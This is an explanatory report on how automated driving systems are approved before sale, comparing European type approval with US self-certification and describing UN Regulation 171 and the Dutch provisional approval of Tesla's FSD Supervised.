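# Approving automated vehicles before sale: European rules for Levels 2 and 3, and the missing US standard for Level 4

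## What is an automated driving system, and which tools can verify one before sale?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all the driving while the system is active. Some systems need a person ready to take over, while others carry passengers or goods with nobody at the wheel.

Vehicle safety rules developed around human drivers. They cover equipment such as brakes, mirrors and lamps, while licensing and traffic law cover the driving. With an automated driving system (ADS), the driving is part of the product, so someone has to judge whether it is good enough. In Europe, a public authority must approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and as of December 2026 none of those standards tests how an ADS drives.

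### The driving task and its limits

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an association of engineers. Its central term is the dynamic driving task, the real-time work of steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to events, planning manoeuvres and signalling to others. The task does not include choosing a destination or a departure time. A system counts as driving automation only if it performs part or all of the task continuously. Automatic emergency braking acts for a moment in a dangerous situation, and ordinary cruise control holds a speed without reacting to traffic, so neither qualifies.

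In a notice on a possible safety framework, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2020) divides what an ADS does into four functions: sensing (collecting data through cameras, radar and other sensors), perception (working out what the objects in the data are), planning (choosing a path) and control (steering, braking and accelerating along that path). A mistake in perception can cause a crash even when the brakes and steering work perfectly.

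Every ADS below the highest level has an operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the manufacturer designed the system for. One ODD might cover slow motorway traffic in fair weather, and another a single military base in daylight at no more than 25 mph. In practice, the limits of an ODD can be unclear. A system that needs visible lane lines may get past a short worn stretch by following the car ahead or a digital map, but be unable to continue if the lines stay missing for longer.

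The fallback is the response when a failure or reaching the edge of the ODD prevents the system from operating normally. A person may resume driving, or the vehicle may reach a minimal risk condition (MRC), which SAE International defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash.

"Minimal" is ambiguous here. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) separates the state a particular ADS can attain from the state one should expect given the vehicle and its surroundings. For example, if an ADS can only stop in its own lane, stopping there is the best it can attain, but it falls short of what one should expect when there is a clear hard shoulder beside the lane. The UN rules of 2026 use the term "mitigated risk condition", and their draft guidance leaves the question fairly open. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle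 should end up fully stopped with the parking brake on, in a place such as the lane, the shoulder, a spot off the highway or the nearest parking space.

### One motorway trip at three levels

SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automation everywhere a typical human could drive). Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most for approval. As an example, a driver joins a motorway and switches on an automated feature, and twenty minutes later a forward sensor fails.

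At Level 2, the feature steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. The driver must watch the road the whole time because the feature cannot recognise some events, and must act at once if a sensor fails. SAE International gives the example of a camera failure in a simpler Level 1 steering feature, where a warning appears just as the feature switches off and the driver must immediately steer. A Level 2 driver must be ready to take back steering and speed control at the same time. *Driving Automation Definitions*, an online gloss on the SAE terms, gives the rule of thumb that a person who has to pay attention is still driving.

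At Level 3 the ADS performs the entire driving task, including watching the road. The person in the driver's seat becomes the fallback user, who need not supervise but must respond to a request to intervene. SAE International compares noticing the request to hearing a telephone ring, which a person can do without listening for it. When a radar sensor fails, the ADS issues the request and keeps driving for several seconds, at reduced speed, while the person takes over. Some failures come without a request, such as a burst tyre, and the fallback user should then feel the car pull to one side and take over.

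If the fallback user does not respond, some Level 3 vehicles can pull onto a shoulder when one is free, but Level 3 does not guarantee this. The vehicle may instead have a backup function that stops it in its lane and turns on the hazard lamps.

At Level 4, the automated driving system monitors the road and responds to failures. It might switch to a redundant component, move out of traffic and stop. The person in the driver's seat is a passenger and may be asleep. As the motorway exit approaches, the system may suggest that the passenger resume driving. If the passenger does not, it brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition by itself. A Level 4 vehicle built for driverless service may have no driver's seat.

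These levels describe how the driver and the system divide the work, and SAE International rejects the idea that Level 4 is "better" than Level 3 or Level 2. Airport shuttles on fenced, fixed courses have operated at Level 4 for decades, while Level 3 driving on open roads in bad weather is a much harder technical problem. The level applies to the feature in use, so one car can offer Level 2 on a country road and Level 3 in a motorway jam.

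Making a system more capable can create a new hazard if the division of work between it and the driver stays the same. The UN rules for Level 2 systems, published on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, warn that drivers supervise a system less as it improves and can even mistake it for full automation.

SAE International states that no complete set of tests could conclusively identify a system's level of automation. The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it intends the system to do, so a Level 4 prototype remains Level 4 even with a safety driver aboard, and a fallback user who falls asleep is still the fallback user. Before an approving authority can test a system, it therefore needs the manufacturer's account of what the system should do, where it should do it, and what it leaves to a person.

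### The tools

Physical tests with pass or fail limits are the traditional way to verify a vehicle. A manufacturer, an authority or a test laboratory puts a finished vehicle through a set manoeuvre and compares the result with a threshold. Under type approval this happens before sale, while NHTSA's checks of self-certified models often happen afterwards. Such a test covers only the situations its writers chose, and a badly chosen threshold can do harm. NHTSA once required heavy vehicles with air brakes to stop in far shorter distances without locking their wheels. Manufacturers added antilock devices that proved unreliable, and some trucks lost their brakes entirely. A federal appeals court struck down the requirements.

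In a document review, the approval authority or its technical experts read the manufacturer's description of the system, its ODD, its known limits and its test results before approval. The European Commission (2022) included this review in its rules for fully automated vehicles because it considered tests alone inadequate for such complex systems. The review's weakness is that it depends on the manufacturer's candour and foresight, since a reviewer will struggle to find a hazard that the engineers missed.

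A process audit examines a manufacturer's safety management system, which covers how the company finds hazards, approves changes, tests software and handles reports from the road. Auditors can do this before approval and repeat it later. NHTSA considers process measures useful for rare "edge" cases and for reliability over a vehicle's life, which a single test of a finished vehicle cannot readily verify. However, a company with good procedures can still release software that misjudges a particular kind of junction.

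In a safety case, the manufacturer uses such material as evidence in a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Under the 2026 UN texts, a type-approval authority or a designated assessor then reviews the safety case, depending on the country, according to the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech (2026). A safety case can cover far more than a track test, including simulation and the reasoning behind each design choice. But the manufacturer selects much of the evidence, and a coherent argument can still rest on a false assumption about traffic.

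Exemptions are for vehicles that do not fit the existing rules. A driverless pod without mirrors, for example, may fail a standard written for vehicles with human drivers. The regulator examines the request before the manufacturer sells or deploys the vehicle, and may attach conditions. NHTSA allowed Nuro to deploy up to 2,500 small delivery vehicles a year for two years, with a top speed of 25 mph and no occupants, and required reports after crashes and at regular intervals. In 2026 it exempted a Zoox passenger car for commercial use, according to *2026 Federal Rules & Regulation* (2026), a digest from AAMVA, the association of North American motor vehicle administrators. An exemption establishes which existing requirements the vehicle may miss, but it does not show that the ADS has passed a federal driving test, because no such test exists.

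Through an operating permit, a state or national authority decides before a service starts whether a company may run its vehicles on certain roads and on what terms. In July 2020, by NHTSA's count, 66 companies held California permits to test with safety drivers, and two of them also had permission to test without one. The UK government's *Automated Vehicles* consultation distinguishes type approval, which covers the vehicle's technical standards, from a separate authorisation, which covers whether it can drive safely and legally without a driver. A permit usually provides little information about how a vehicle would perform on roads outside the issuing authority's territory. Records from supervised testing also mix the system's performance with the safety driver's corrections.

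The last tool is voluntary standards, which engineering and standards bodies write and developers apply during design, sometimes with an outside assessor. BSI, for instance, offers guidance on showing that Level 3 and Level 4 systems are safe. Compliance is optional unless a law or contract requires it, and public statements of compliance can give little detail. By June 2020, 23 developers and carmakers had published safety self-assessments at NHTSA's invitation, in a format that let them describe their approach without revealing proprietary details.

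### Why a braking test transfers poorly to driving software

Physical testing works well for brakes. The US standard for light-vehicle brakes, FMVSS 135, sets requirements for brakes in working order and separate ones for brakes whose power assistance has failed. A tester can fix the speed, the load and the road surface, measure the stop, and expect another laboratory to get the same result. The tester can also infer a good deal about other stops from that result, because the physics changes little from one road to the next.

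Driving has no comparable short list of conditions. If a tester picks ten features of a scene, such as the light, the rain, the speed of the car ahead and the position of a pedestrian, and allows five values for each, there are 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, combinations. Testing one combination a minute, day and night, would take more than eighteen years and still leave out most of what other people do on a road. NHTSA concluded in 2020 that no physical obstacle course could come close to reproducing the situations an ADS must handle.

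The right response also depends on the context. A shorter stop is nearly always better in a brake test, but in traffic, hard braking may save a pedestrian or cause a rear-end collision. SAE International gives the example of a Level 4 vehicle that stops because an object in its lane seems too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the vehicle's cameras and sees an empty bag. The brakes worked, but to judge whether the vehicle should have stopped, a tester has to know what the object was, what the sensors could have shown and who was following.

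Differences between systems make a common test even harder. One ADS may work only below 30 mph in a city centre and another only on motorways, so a single course may suit neither. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) fail in different ways, so a rule modelled on FMVSS 135 might need a separate failure test for each. NHTSA foresaw having to rewrite such rules every time the technology changed. Developers could also tune their software to a published course, and software that performs well there may do worse on public roads.

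A manufacturer can also change a car's driving software years after selling it, and NHTSA noted that the car's operational design domain could later be entirely different from the one at certification. A track test covers only the software version tested. Unless somebody decides which changes require new evidence, the certificate gradually stops matching the system in the car.

Track tests are still useful, and the dispute is about what to add to them. NHTSA thought an obstacle course might be necessary as a baseline, much as crash tests sample a few of the ways cars collide. DGITM's *Use of scenarios for safety demonstration* (2023), from the French transport ministry, describes the UN approach as a combination of audits, simulation, track tests and tests in real traffic. The 2026 UN drafts go further beyond track tests. In a March session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated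 Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explained that the drafts rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass or fail tests. The UN regulation for type-approval countries is not yet in force, because governments have six months to object under the notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July.

These broader tools cover situations that can't be staged on a track, but they depend on judgement, so two competent assessors may disagree about the same safety case. This is a particular problem in the United States, where a federal safety standard must be objective enough that repeating a test under the same conditions gives identical results.

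## How does European type approval differ from American self-certification?

Suppose a manufacturer has developed a small petrol hatchback with no automated driving features and wants to sell it in both Europe and the United States. This example shows how the two procedures work without the added complications of driving software.

### The hatchback in Europe

*Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) sets out the type-approval procedure for cars, vans, lorries, buses and trailers. The manufacturer first chooses an approval authority in one member state, such as Germany's KBA or the Netherlands' RDW. The manufacturer then sends that authority an application and an information folder containing the drawings, data and photographs that define the vehicle type.

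A manufacturer cannot apply for approval of the same type in another member state if an authority has refused or withdrawn approval, or if the manufacturer has withdrawn an application. The manufacturer must declare that none of this has happened, and the authority must reject a version with changes too slight to make it a new type.

A technical service, which is a testing organisation the authority designates, then tests cars that represent the type. It must be independent of the people who design and build the car. It can run the tests in its own laboratory or supervise them at the manufacturer's. For a limited list of subjects, the manufacturer's accredited test department may run the tests if the company keeps it separate from design and production. Where a test allows a range of values, the technical service may pick any value in the range, which makes it harder to prepare a car for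 one known test. Simulation can replace a physical test only for listed subjects, and only if the manufacturer asks and the authority agrees. The authority and the technical service can also demand access to any software they consider necessary for their work.

The manufacturer can present the whole car at once, or collect separate certificates for systems such as the brakes and lamps and submit the set. Before issuing the final certificate, the authority checks that the factory has procedures to keep production in line with the approved type. It must refuse even a car that meets every requirement if it finds that the car poses a serious safety risk.

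The authority certifies the design of a vehicle type. The manufacturer then issues a certificate of conformity for each car it builds, stating that the car matches the approved type. (Since 5 July 2026 the manufacturer has had to supply this certificate as electronic data.) European approval therefore includes some self-certification. The authority checks samples from production, at least every three years where no other rule sets the frequency.

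With these papers the manufacturer can sell the hatchback anywhere in the EU. If Germany has approved the type, Spain cannot keep it off Spanish roads merely because its officials prefer a tougher test.

When the manufacturer changes something recorded in the approval file, it must tell the authority, which decides how much of the approval work to repeat. A small change may need only new pages in the file, while a larger one may need new tests or a new approval.

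Once the hatchback is on sale, a market surveillance authority also checks it. This authority may belong to the same organisation as the approval authority but must work independently of it. Each year, each member state must test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 new vehicles registered the year before, with a minimum of five. A country with two million new registrations must therefore run at least 50 tests, including at least ten on emissions, and spread them over all the models on its market. The European Commission also runs its own tests, which it may not assign to the technical service that did the original tests.

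If a surveillance authority finds a serious risk, it orders the manufacturer to correct the problem. If the manufacturer does too little, national authorities can stop sales or recall the cars. The other member states then have a month to object. If neither they nor the Commission objects, they must all take similar measures. If there is an objection, the Commission decides. Owners pay nothing for the repair.

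### The same car in the United States

The American procedure comes from the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 (the Vehicle Safety Act), under which NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS). The manufacturer works out which standards apply to the hatchback, satisfies itself that the car complies, and certifies this with a permanent label on each car, usually in the driver's door opening. It then starts selling the car without having applied for approval or received a certificate.

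NHTSA publishes a test procedure for each standard, but the manufacturer does not have to follow it. As NHTSA explained in *Removing Regulatory Barriers for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2019), certification means that the car would pass if someone ran the test. A manufacturer can reach that conclusion from its own tests, simulation or engineering calculations. It breaks the law if it issues a certificate when, exercising reasonable care, it had reason to know that the certificate was false or misleading.

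NHTSA checks cars afterwards by buying them from dealers, as an ordinary customer would, and sending them to contract laboratories that run the published procedures. The U.S. Code's *§ 30111. Standards* requires the Secretary of Transportation, who has delegated this work to NHTSA, to keep a five-year testing plan. The department sets the priorities, and the section doesn't require a minimum number of tests, as the European rules do. If the hatchback fails, the manufacturer must notify owners and fix the fault at its own expense.

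The Act also covers safety defects. If the hatchback's fuel line tends to crack and start fires, the manufacturer has to recall the cars even if they comply with every FMVSS. Manufacturers usually decide on recalls themselves. If one refuses, NHTSA can investigate, formally find that a defect exists and order the recall. The manufacturer can challenge the order in court.

The two methods differ most while a regulator's doubts about a car are unresolved. A European authority can withhold the hatchback's certificate, and the manufacturer cannot sell the car in the meantime. In the United States, sales generally continue while NHTSA gathers evidence.

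### The legal conditions for a federal standard

The U.S. Code requires each FMVSS that NHTSA issues to be practicable, to meet the need for motor vehicle safety and to be stated in objective terms. Manufacturers can challenge a new standard in a federal appeals court, which compares it with the evidence NHTSA collected. Two such cases from the 1970s still show how courts apply these conditions.

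NHTSA interprets "practicable" to cover both technology and cost. The truck-brake rule that led to unreliable antilock devices failed this condition. In *Paccar, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1978), Judge Ely accepted that the rule's goals were practicable. NHTSA had relaxed the stopping distance required at 60 mph in several steps, from 217 feet in the first proposal to 293 feet, and some trucks met the requirements easily. The serious problems began with mass production. The court held that the rule was neither reasonable nor practicable when it took effect, because NHTSA had a duty to ensure that the systems it required would be reliable in use.

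The same court was more lenient about whether NHTSA had shown a need for safety, which the companies argued it had not. Ely conceded that no direct evidence linked shorter braking distances to a particular number of prevented accidents, but he found enough support in studies of truck crashes and in common sense about heavy trucks sharing the road with cars that stop much sooner. By this reasoning, NHTSA might not need a precise forecast of lives saved to justify a standard for automated driving.

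Objectivity has been the hardest condition to meet. In the early 1970s NHTSA wanted cars to protect people who had not fastened a seat belt, which in practice meant airbags. Its rule, Standard 208, required manufacturers to crash cars into a barrier at 30 mph with dummies inside and keep the dummies' injury readings below set limits. Manufacturers complained that the dummy specification was so loose that different dummies gave different results. NHTSA agreed that the specification was inadequate. It promised not to hold a failed government test against a manufacturer if the car had passed the manufacturer's own properly conducted test and differences between the dummies explained the conflicting results.

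Judge Peck, in *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), found that promise insufficient. He wrote that a compliance test is objective if it can give identical results under identical conditions, if a rational procedure can decisively demonstrate compliance, and if the result depends on instrument readings rather than human opinion. The court struck out the dummy clause and told NHTSA to delay the airbag requirement until manufacturers had had a reasonable time to work with a proper specification. It also sent the rule back because soft-top convertibles could never pass the rollover test, and Congress had not intended safety standards to eliminate them.

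Judge Miller dissented in part. He thought "objective" should mean measurable, and that this condition applied to the performance a standard requires, not to the equipment used to check it. In the rollover test, he noted, the dummy had to stay inside the car. Anyone could see whether it had, but the requirement would fail under the majority's definition because no instrument took a reading. Miller also warned that the decision could delay a life-saving device indefinitely.

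NHTSA has followed the majority's definition in practice and repeated it almost word for word in 2019. The definition is hard to apply to questions such as whether a car approached a crossing carefully enough, and it is the main legal obstacle to a standard based on a safety case.

NHTSA can't solve the problem by publishing guidance. Under federal law since 2015, the Transportation Department's vehicle safety guidelines do not bind anyone, and the department cannot base an enforcement action on a failure to follow them unless the conduct also violates a statute, standard or regulation.

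European approval law leaves more room for judgement. Technical services are expected to use reproducible procedures, but authorities can consider more than instrument readings. An authority can ask for documents until it understands how a system works, and it can refuse a compliant car that it considers dangerous. This discretion suits document reviews and audits, although assessors may disagree.

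### When no rule covers a feature

In the United States, a manufacturer can generally add a feature that drives a car on motorways without asking NHTSA for approval. If the car keeps its steering wheel, pedals and normal seats and still meets the existing federal standards, the manufacturer certifies it and sells it. No federal standard includes a test of how the feature drives, and NHTSA stated in 2019 that none prohibits fitting an automated system. Removing the controls is harder because some standards were written for cars with a human driver. The manufacturer remains responsible for defects, and a state may restrict where people use the feature.

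In the EU, a manufacturer can add a feature such as a heated steering wheel without waiting for a regulation on it, so the rule sometimes quoted, "everything is forbidden unless a rule allows it", is slightly exaggerated. But the car must comply with all the acts listed in Annex II of Regulation 2018/858, some of which restrict what the steering may do without the driver. If a feature conflicts with one of these acts, the manufacturer needs a new or amended rule, or an exemption for new technology under Article 39.

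*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026) is a recent example of a rule having to come before approval. It added driver control assistance systems and automated valet parking to the Annex II list, so that manufacturers could obtain EU whole-vehicle approval for unlimited numbers of vehicles with these systems. The European Commission signed it on 23 March 2026, and it entered into force in June. The corresponding UN rules on driver assistance had appeared in the EU's Official Journal in November 2024, about nineteen months before the new entry.

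### The UN agreements of 1958 and 1998

Countries coordinate these rules through WP.29, a UN forum in Geneva that works under two treaties. One of these, the 1958 Agreement, suits countries that use type approval. Its members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. Members write UN Regulations together, and a country that applies one must recognise approvals that the others grant under it, according to Inside Global Tech. If a Japanese authority approves a headlamp under a UN Regulation, a European manufacturer can fit that headlamp without paying for another approval.

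A UN Regulation binds only the members that apply it, and they usually have to take further steps domestically. The EU adds a UN Regulation to its own approval requirements by listing it in Annex II. If the EU voted for the Regulation for the purpose of whole-vehicle approval, the Commission must also adopt an act setting the dates from which it is compulsory.

The 1998 Agreement produces Global Technical Regulations (GTRs), and its members include the United States, China and Canada. A GTR is a common template with no provision for members to recognise one another's approvals. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each member is expected to start its national process for adopting all or part of the text after a vote in Geneva. If a member decides at the end of that process that it cannot adopt the text, it sends WP.29 a written notice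 with its reasons.

The United States belongs only to the 1998 Agreement, largely because of how its law is structured. No US authority approves car types for safety, so NHTSA has no certificate to offer other countries in exchange for theirs. Accepting a foreign certificate in place of the manufacturer's own declaration would also change who answers for the car under the Vehicle Safety Act. A global technical regulation (GTR) adopted by vote in Geneva cannot bind anyone in the United States until NHTSA has proposed a standard, considered public comments and shown that the text is practicable, objective and needed. An appeals court may then review the record. Because of this division, the 2026 rules on automated driving come as two texts, one under each agreement.

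### The case for each method

The main attraction of type approval is that an authority can stop a bad design before anyone buys it. The truck-brake affair shows what can happen otherwise. According to Ely, one haulage company found in a spot check that 65 percent of the antilock devices on its new trailers were malfunctioning. General Motors found 59 percent not working in its own check. Operators did not always report the faults, and some simply disconnected the warning light. NHTSA admitted in court in July 1976 that it had run no compliance tests since the rule took effect more than a year earlier. It had cited the lack of reported accidents as evidence that the devices worked.

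That is a poor record for a method that depends on finding faults after sale. But type approval might not have done much better here. The trucks had the antilock devices because of a government rule, and the court noted that the problems appeared with use, not at the factory. A technical service testing a few new trucks could easily have passed them.

Critics of type approval also say it is slow, and that the delay does harm if the new feature would have prevented crashes. Testing and paperwork take part of that time, but for new technology the longer wait is often for regulators to write the rule. The United States is not obviously quicker at writing rules. NHTSA issued 24 notices on the airbag rule between 1969 and 1972, the court then sent the rule back, and airbags became compulsory in all new cars only in the late 1990s. The advantage of the American system is that manufacturers can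 sell a feature without waiting for a standard, but this also means a feature can be on the road for years without one.

A second criticism is that manufacturers can choose which authority to apply to. They pay fees to the member state where they apply, so an authority known for being strict may lose work to an easier one. Defenders point to the safeguards in the 2018 regulation. A manufacturer cannot try again elsewhere after a refusal. The European Commission assesses each active authority every five years and looks at a random sample of its approvals. An authority in another country can also refuse to recognise an approval that breaks the rules, and the Commission settles any dispute. These measures make a careless approval riskier for the authority that grants it, but they do little to stop a manufacturer from choosing a lenient authority in the first place. The Commission's visit to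 an authority also normally lasts no more than two days.

The diesel emissions scandal is the best-known failure of approval before sale. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that detected laboratory emissions tests and turned the emission controls fully on only during them. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. European authorities had approved these cars after the cars passed their tests. Researchers exposed the difference between laboratory and road emissions by driving cars fitted with measuring equipment on ordinary American roads.

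US emissions law is an exception to self-certification, because the Environmental Protection Agency issues its own certificate before a manufacturer may sell a car. Volkswagen therefore deceived authorities on both continents, so the scandal is not the argument for the American method that some people take it to be. It does show that a fixed, predictable test is weak evidence about software, because software can behave differently when it detects the test. The European Union responded in its 2018 regulation by explicitly banning designs that make a car perform differently in tests and break the rules in normal use. The regulation also gave authorities access to software and introduced the minimum number of surveillance tests. But authorities still have to detect violations, and 50 tests a year is few for a large national market.

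Supporters of self-certification reply that manufacturers know their products better than any official and have strong reasons to be careful. A recall can cover millions of cars at the manufacturer's expense, and people can sue. In *Contini by Contini v. Hyundai Motor Co* (1995), the federal trial court for the Southern District of New York was preparing to explain a federal seat-belt standard to a jury in a case against the carmaker. Such a case can go ahead without any action by the agency. But lawsuits usually follow an injury, and a recall comes only after someone has noticed a pattern. Neither threat is much help with a fault that the manufacturer does not know about.

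A simple comparison of road deaths cannot isolate the effect of how the EU and the United States approve cars. The United States has a considerably higher death rate, but Americans also drive more, often in larger vehicles, and the roads, speed limits and traffic enforcement differ.

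## What do European rules require of Level 2 driver assistance?

At Level 2 the driver is still driving, so the European rules deal with the driver's attention as much as with the car's steering. The main rule is *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts WP.29. It applies to cars, vans, buses and lorries, and covers driver control assistance systems (DCAS), which are hardware and software that help a driver with both steering and speed for a sustained period. The driver remains responsible however much of the driving the system does.

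### System limits

The regulation has three grades of requirement. "Shall" on its own means the system must comply in every relevant test. "Shall aim to" covers results the system should normally achieve but may sometimes miss, such as avoiding a collision once it has detected the risk. "Shall be designed to" covers requirements that assessors can check more easily by examining the design than by measuring the car. Because of these last two grades, much of a Level 2 approval depends on judgement.

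The manufacturer must declare the system's boundaries, meaning the limits of the conditions it can handle. When the system detects that it has crossed a boundary, it must notify the driver immediately and withdraw its help in a way the driver can manage. The manufacturer must also list any boundaries the system cannot detect, for example if its cameras do not recognise black ice, and satisfy the approval authority that these do not make the system unsafe.

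The system must display the speed limit it detects. When the limit drops below the car's set speed, the system must slow the car to the new limit. A driver can still choose a higher speed on a particular stretch, but the 2024 text does not allow a standing offset, such as "always 10 percent over". Standing offsets became an issue in the Tesla case.

### Driver monitoring

A DCAS must check whether the driver's hands are on the wheel and whether the driver is looking at the road, mainly by tracking the eyes. Looking at the instrument panel counts as looking away. Above 10 km/h, the 2024 text sets the latest time for each warning:

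| Stage | Eyes off the road | Hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | 5 seconds | 5 seconds, or 10 if the eyes are on the road |
| Stronger warning, with sound or vibration | 8 seconds | 15 seconds, or 20 |
| Instruction to take control at once | 13 seconds | None |
| Start of the automatic stop | 18 seconds | 25 seconds, or 30 |

At 130 km/h, a car covers about 180 metres before the first eye warning must appear and about 650 metres before the automatic stop must begin. A manufacturer may use shorter intervals or skip stages.

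If the car has certain lane-change features, it must be able to move into a slower or emergency lane during an automatic stop on a motorway when this is safe. If a driver ignores the warnings so often that the car begins more than one such stop, the system must stay off until the next engine start.

According to the regulation's introduction, monitoring can detect physical signs of inattention but cannot directly assess whether the driver is thinking about the road. The driver counts as attentive again after looking back at the road for as little as 200 milliseconds, although the manufacturer must have a way to handle repeated short glances away.

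### Hands-off driving and manoeuvres

Regulation 171 distinguishes manoeuvres by who starts them. The driver may command a lane change, or the system may propose one and wait for the driver to confirm it. In a system-initiated manoeuvre, the system gives notice and proceeds unless the driver intervenes.

The lane-change rules show how specific the regulation can be. If a car is travelling at 100 km/h on a motorway with a 130 km/h limit and its rear sensors detect nothing in the next lane, the system must assume that another car is approaching at 130 km/h from just beyond the sensors' range. It may change lanes only if that car could stay at least one second behind without braking harder than 3 m/s². The other car gains about 3 metres before it brakes and 12 metres while braking, and the one-second gap is 28 metres, so the sensors must reach back at least 43 metres. If the first car were travelling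 at 60 km/h, they would need to reach about 87 metres, because the other car would be closing much faster.

The amendments that apply determine what a system may do without the driver's hands on the wheel or the driver's confirmation. The original regulation took effect on 22 September 2024 and left its hands-off provisions blank. According to the United Nations (2025), the 01 series of amendments became binding on 26 September 2025, after the six-month objection period. The Japanese transport ministry's *DCAS（縦・横方向の運行補助機能）について* (MLIT, 2025) describes the new functions. On motorways, a system may now keep its lane with the driver's hands off the wheel, and change lanes if the driver commands or confirms it. It may also start a lane change itself, but only while the driver's hands are on the wheel. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported that BMW was the first manufacturer in Germany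 to obtain approval for a hands-off system under the regulation.

WP.29 adopted the 02 series of amendments in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). It would allow the system to initiate manoeuvres while the driver's hands are off the wheel on motorways, but would require hands on the wheel everywhere else, including in cities. The series is not yet in force. Most of the pending amendments could take effect on 28 January 2027, according to a UN status report of 17 November summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

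Some governments questioned the pace of these changes. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) records that in the January 2026 session of the UN working party on automated vehicles, China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the drafting group replied that each series added new uses and did not correct safety faults in the previous one. This did not settle the question about evidence, and the working party's chair said safety data from all delegations would be welcome. Norway's representative supported the better driver monitoring but warned that the new freedoms could bring DCAS too close to automated driving.

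### Regulation 79 and whole-vehicle approval

An older rule, UN Regulation 79, still governs steering equipment and the automatic steering functions approved under it, unless the manufacturer declares those functions part of a DCAS. It also sets the technical requirements for the automatic stop. A 2025 proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2025) would require manufacturers to seek approval for hands-free steering and system-initiated lane changes under the 01 or later series of amendments to Regulation 171, instead of Regulation 79.

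In Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188, the European Commission added DCAS to the list for EU whole-vehicle approval on an "if fitted" basis. A manufacturer can sell a car without a DCAS, but if the car has one, the authority now checks it as part of whole-vehicle approval. The change does not permit any function that Regulation 171 forbids.

### Names, validation and reports

A binding clause in the 2024 text prohibits manufacturers from describing a system in their manuals, videos and websites in a way that would mislead customers about its capabilities, limits or level of automation. The text does not ban particular product names, and the authorities decide whether a name breaks this clause. The introduction also recommends that manufacturers avoid marketing terms that national authorities have found misleading.

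Before approval, the authority audits the manufacturer's safety documentation, and testers drive the car on a track and on public roads. The manufacturer may also use simulation if it can show that the results are credible.

After approval, the manufacturer must keep monitoring the system, report safety-critical occurrences, and submit periodic reports. The regulation defines safety-critical occurrences as collisions that happen while the system is on and in which someone needs medical assistance or an airbag or similar device deploys. "On" includes stand-by, so a collision counts even if the system had stopped steering but remained ready to resume. A later supplement gives the authorities guidance on sharing incident information through a common database. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2025), all 41 parties present voted for it.

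### How the Article 39 exemption works

Article 39 of the EU's 2018 type-approval regulation lets an authority approve new technology that conflicts with an existing rule. The procedure has five steps:

1. The manufacturer applies to one national authority. It explains which rules the technology conflicts with and presents test results showing that safety and environmental protection are at least equivalent to what those rules provide.
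2. If the authority accepts this, it can issue a provisional approval, valid only in its own country.
3. The authority notifies the European Commission and the other member states and sends them the file.
4. Any other member state may accept the provisional approval for its own territory without waiting for an EU decision.
5. The member states vote on EU-wide authorisation in the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 states, and these must represent at least 65 percent of the EU's population.

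If the Commission refuses authorisation, the provisional approval ends six months later. If it grants authorisation, Article 40 requires it to start changing the rules that the technology did not fit. For a DCAS, that means proposing amendments to Regulation 171. The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety organisation in Brussels, argues in *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* that a vote on one manufacturer's product therefore becomes a major policy decision made by the committee in private. The Finnish transport agency, Traficom (2026), expects the rule change to take about two years, after which every manufacturer could use the technology.

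### The Dutch approval of Tesla's system

On 10 April 2026 the Dutch authority RDW granted provisional approval to Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) Supervised. The system steers, brakes and accelerates on motorways, country roads and city streets while the driver supervises. RDW stressed that the car is not self-driving. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be ready to take it back immediately, and a driver who repeatedly fails to pay attention temporarily loses access to the system.

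Tesla's system could not be approved under Regulation 171 alone. Traficom identified hands-off driving outside motorways as the main difference from systems already on the market. Tesla's speed control can also follow other traffic when the detected limit seems uncertain or inaccurate. The system needed further exemptions because the regulation is written for separate functions, such as lane keeping and lane changing, while Tesla's software works as a single system. It would still need an exemption under the 02 series, which requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel outside motorways.

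RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, which followed questions in the Dutch parliament in June, describes the evidence for the approval. RDW staff carried out more than 1,000 test runs over more than 18 months, with over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads. The tests covered busy city traffic, many types of road and extreme weather. RDW has not published a list of the track scenarios or their results.

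It also used data from 1.8 million km driven in Europe by test vehicles with FSD Supervised. Tesla compared these vehicles with its newest models without the system, which met European safety rules. RDW validated how Tesla collected the data and checked that the data were complete, verifiable and accurate. Its data experts then reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis. RDW calls this an independent review but does not mention recalculating the results from the raw data, which would be a stronger check.

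The choice of comparison group has some merit. New Teslas with and without the system have similar brakes, crash structures and emergency functions, so differences between car makes should not distort the result much. A comparison with the average European car, which is much older, would have made Tesla look better than it should.

But the drivers and roads may differ between the two groups. People in test vehicles know they are testing and probably supervise more carefully than an owner on a familiar commute. RDW has not said how it adjusted for either difference, or whether drivers in the comparison group were using other assistance at the time. The crash rates are also unpublished, and RDW says commercial confidentiality limits what it can release.

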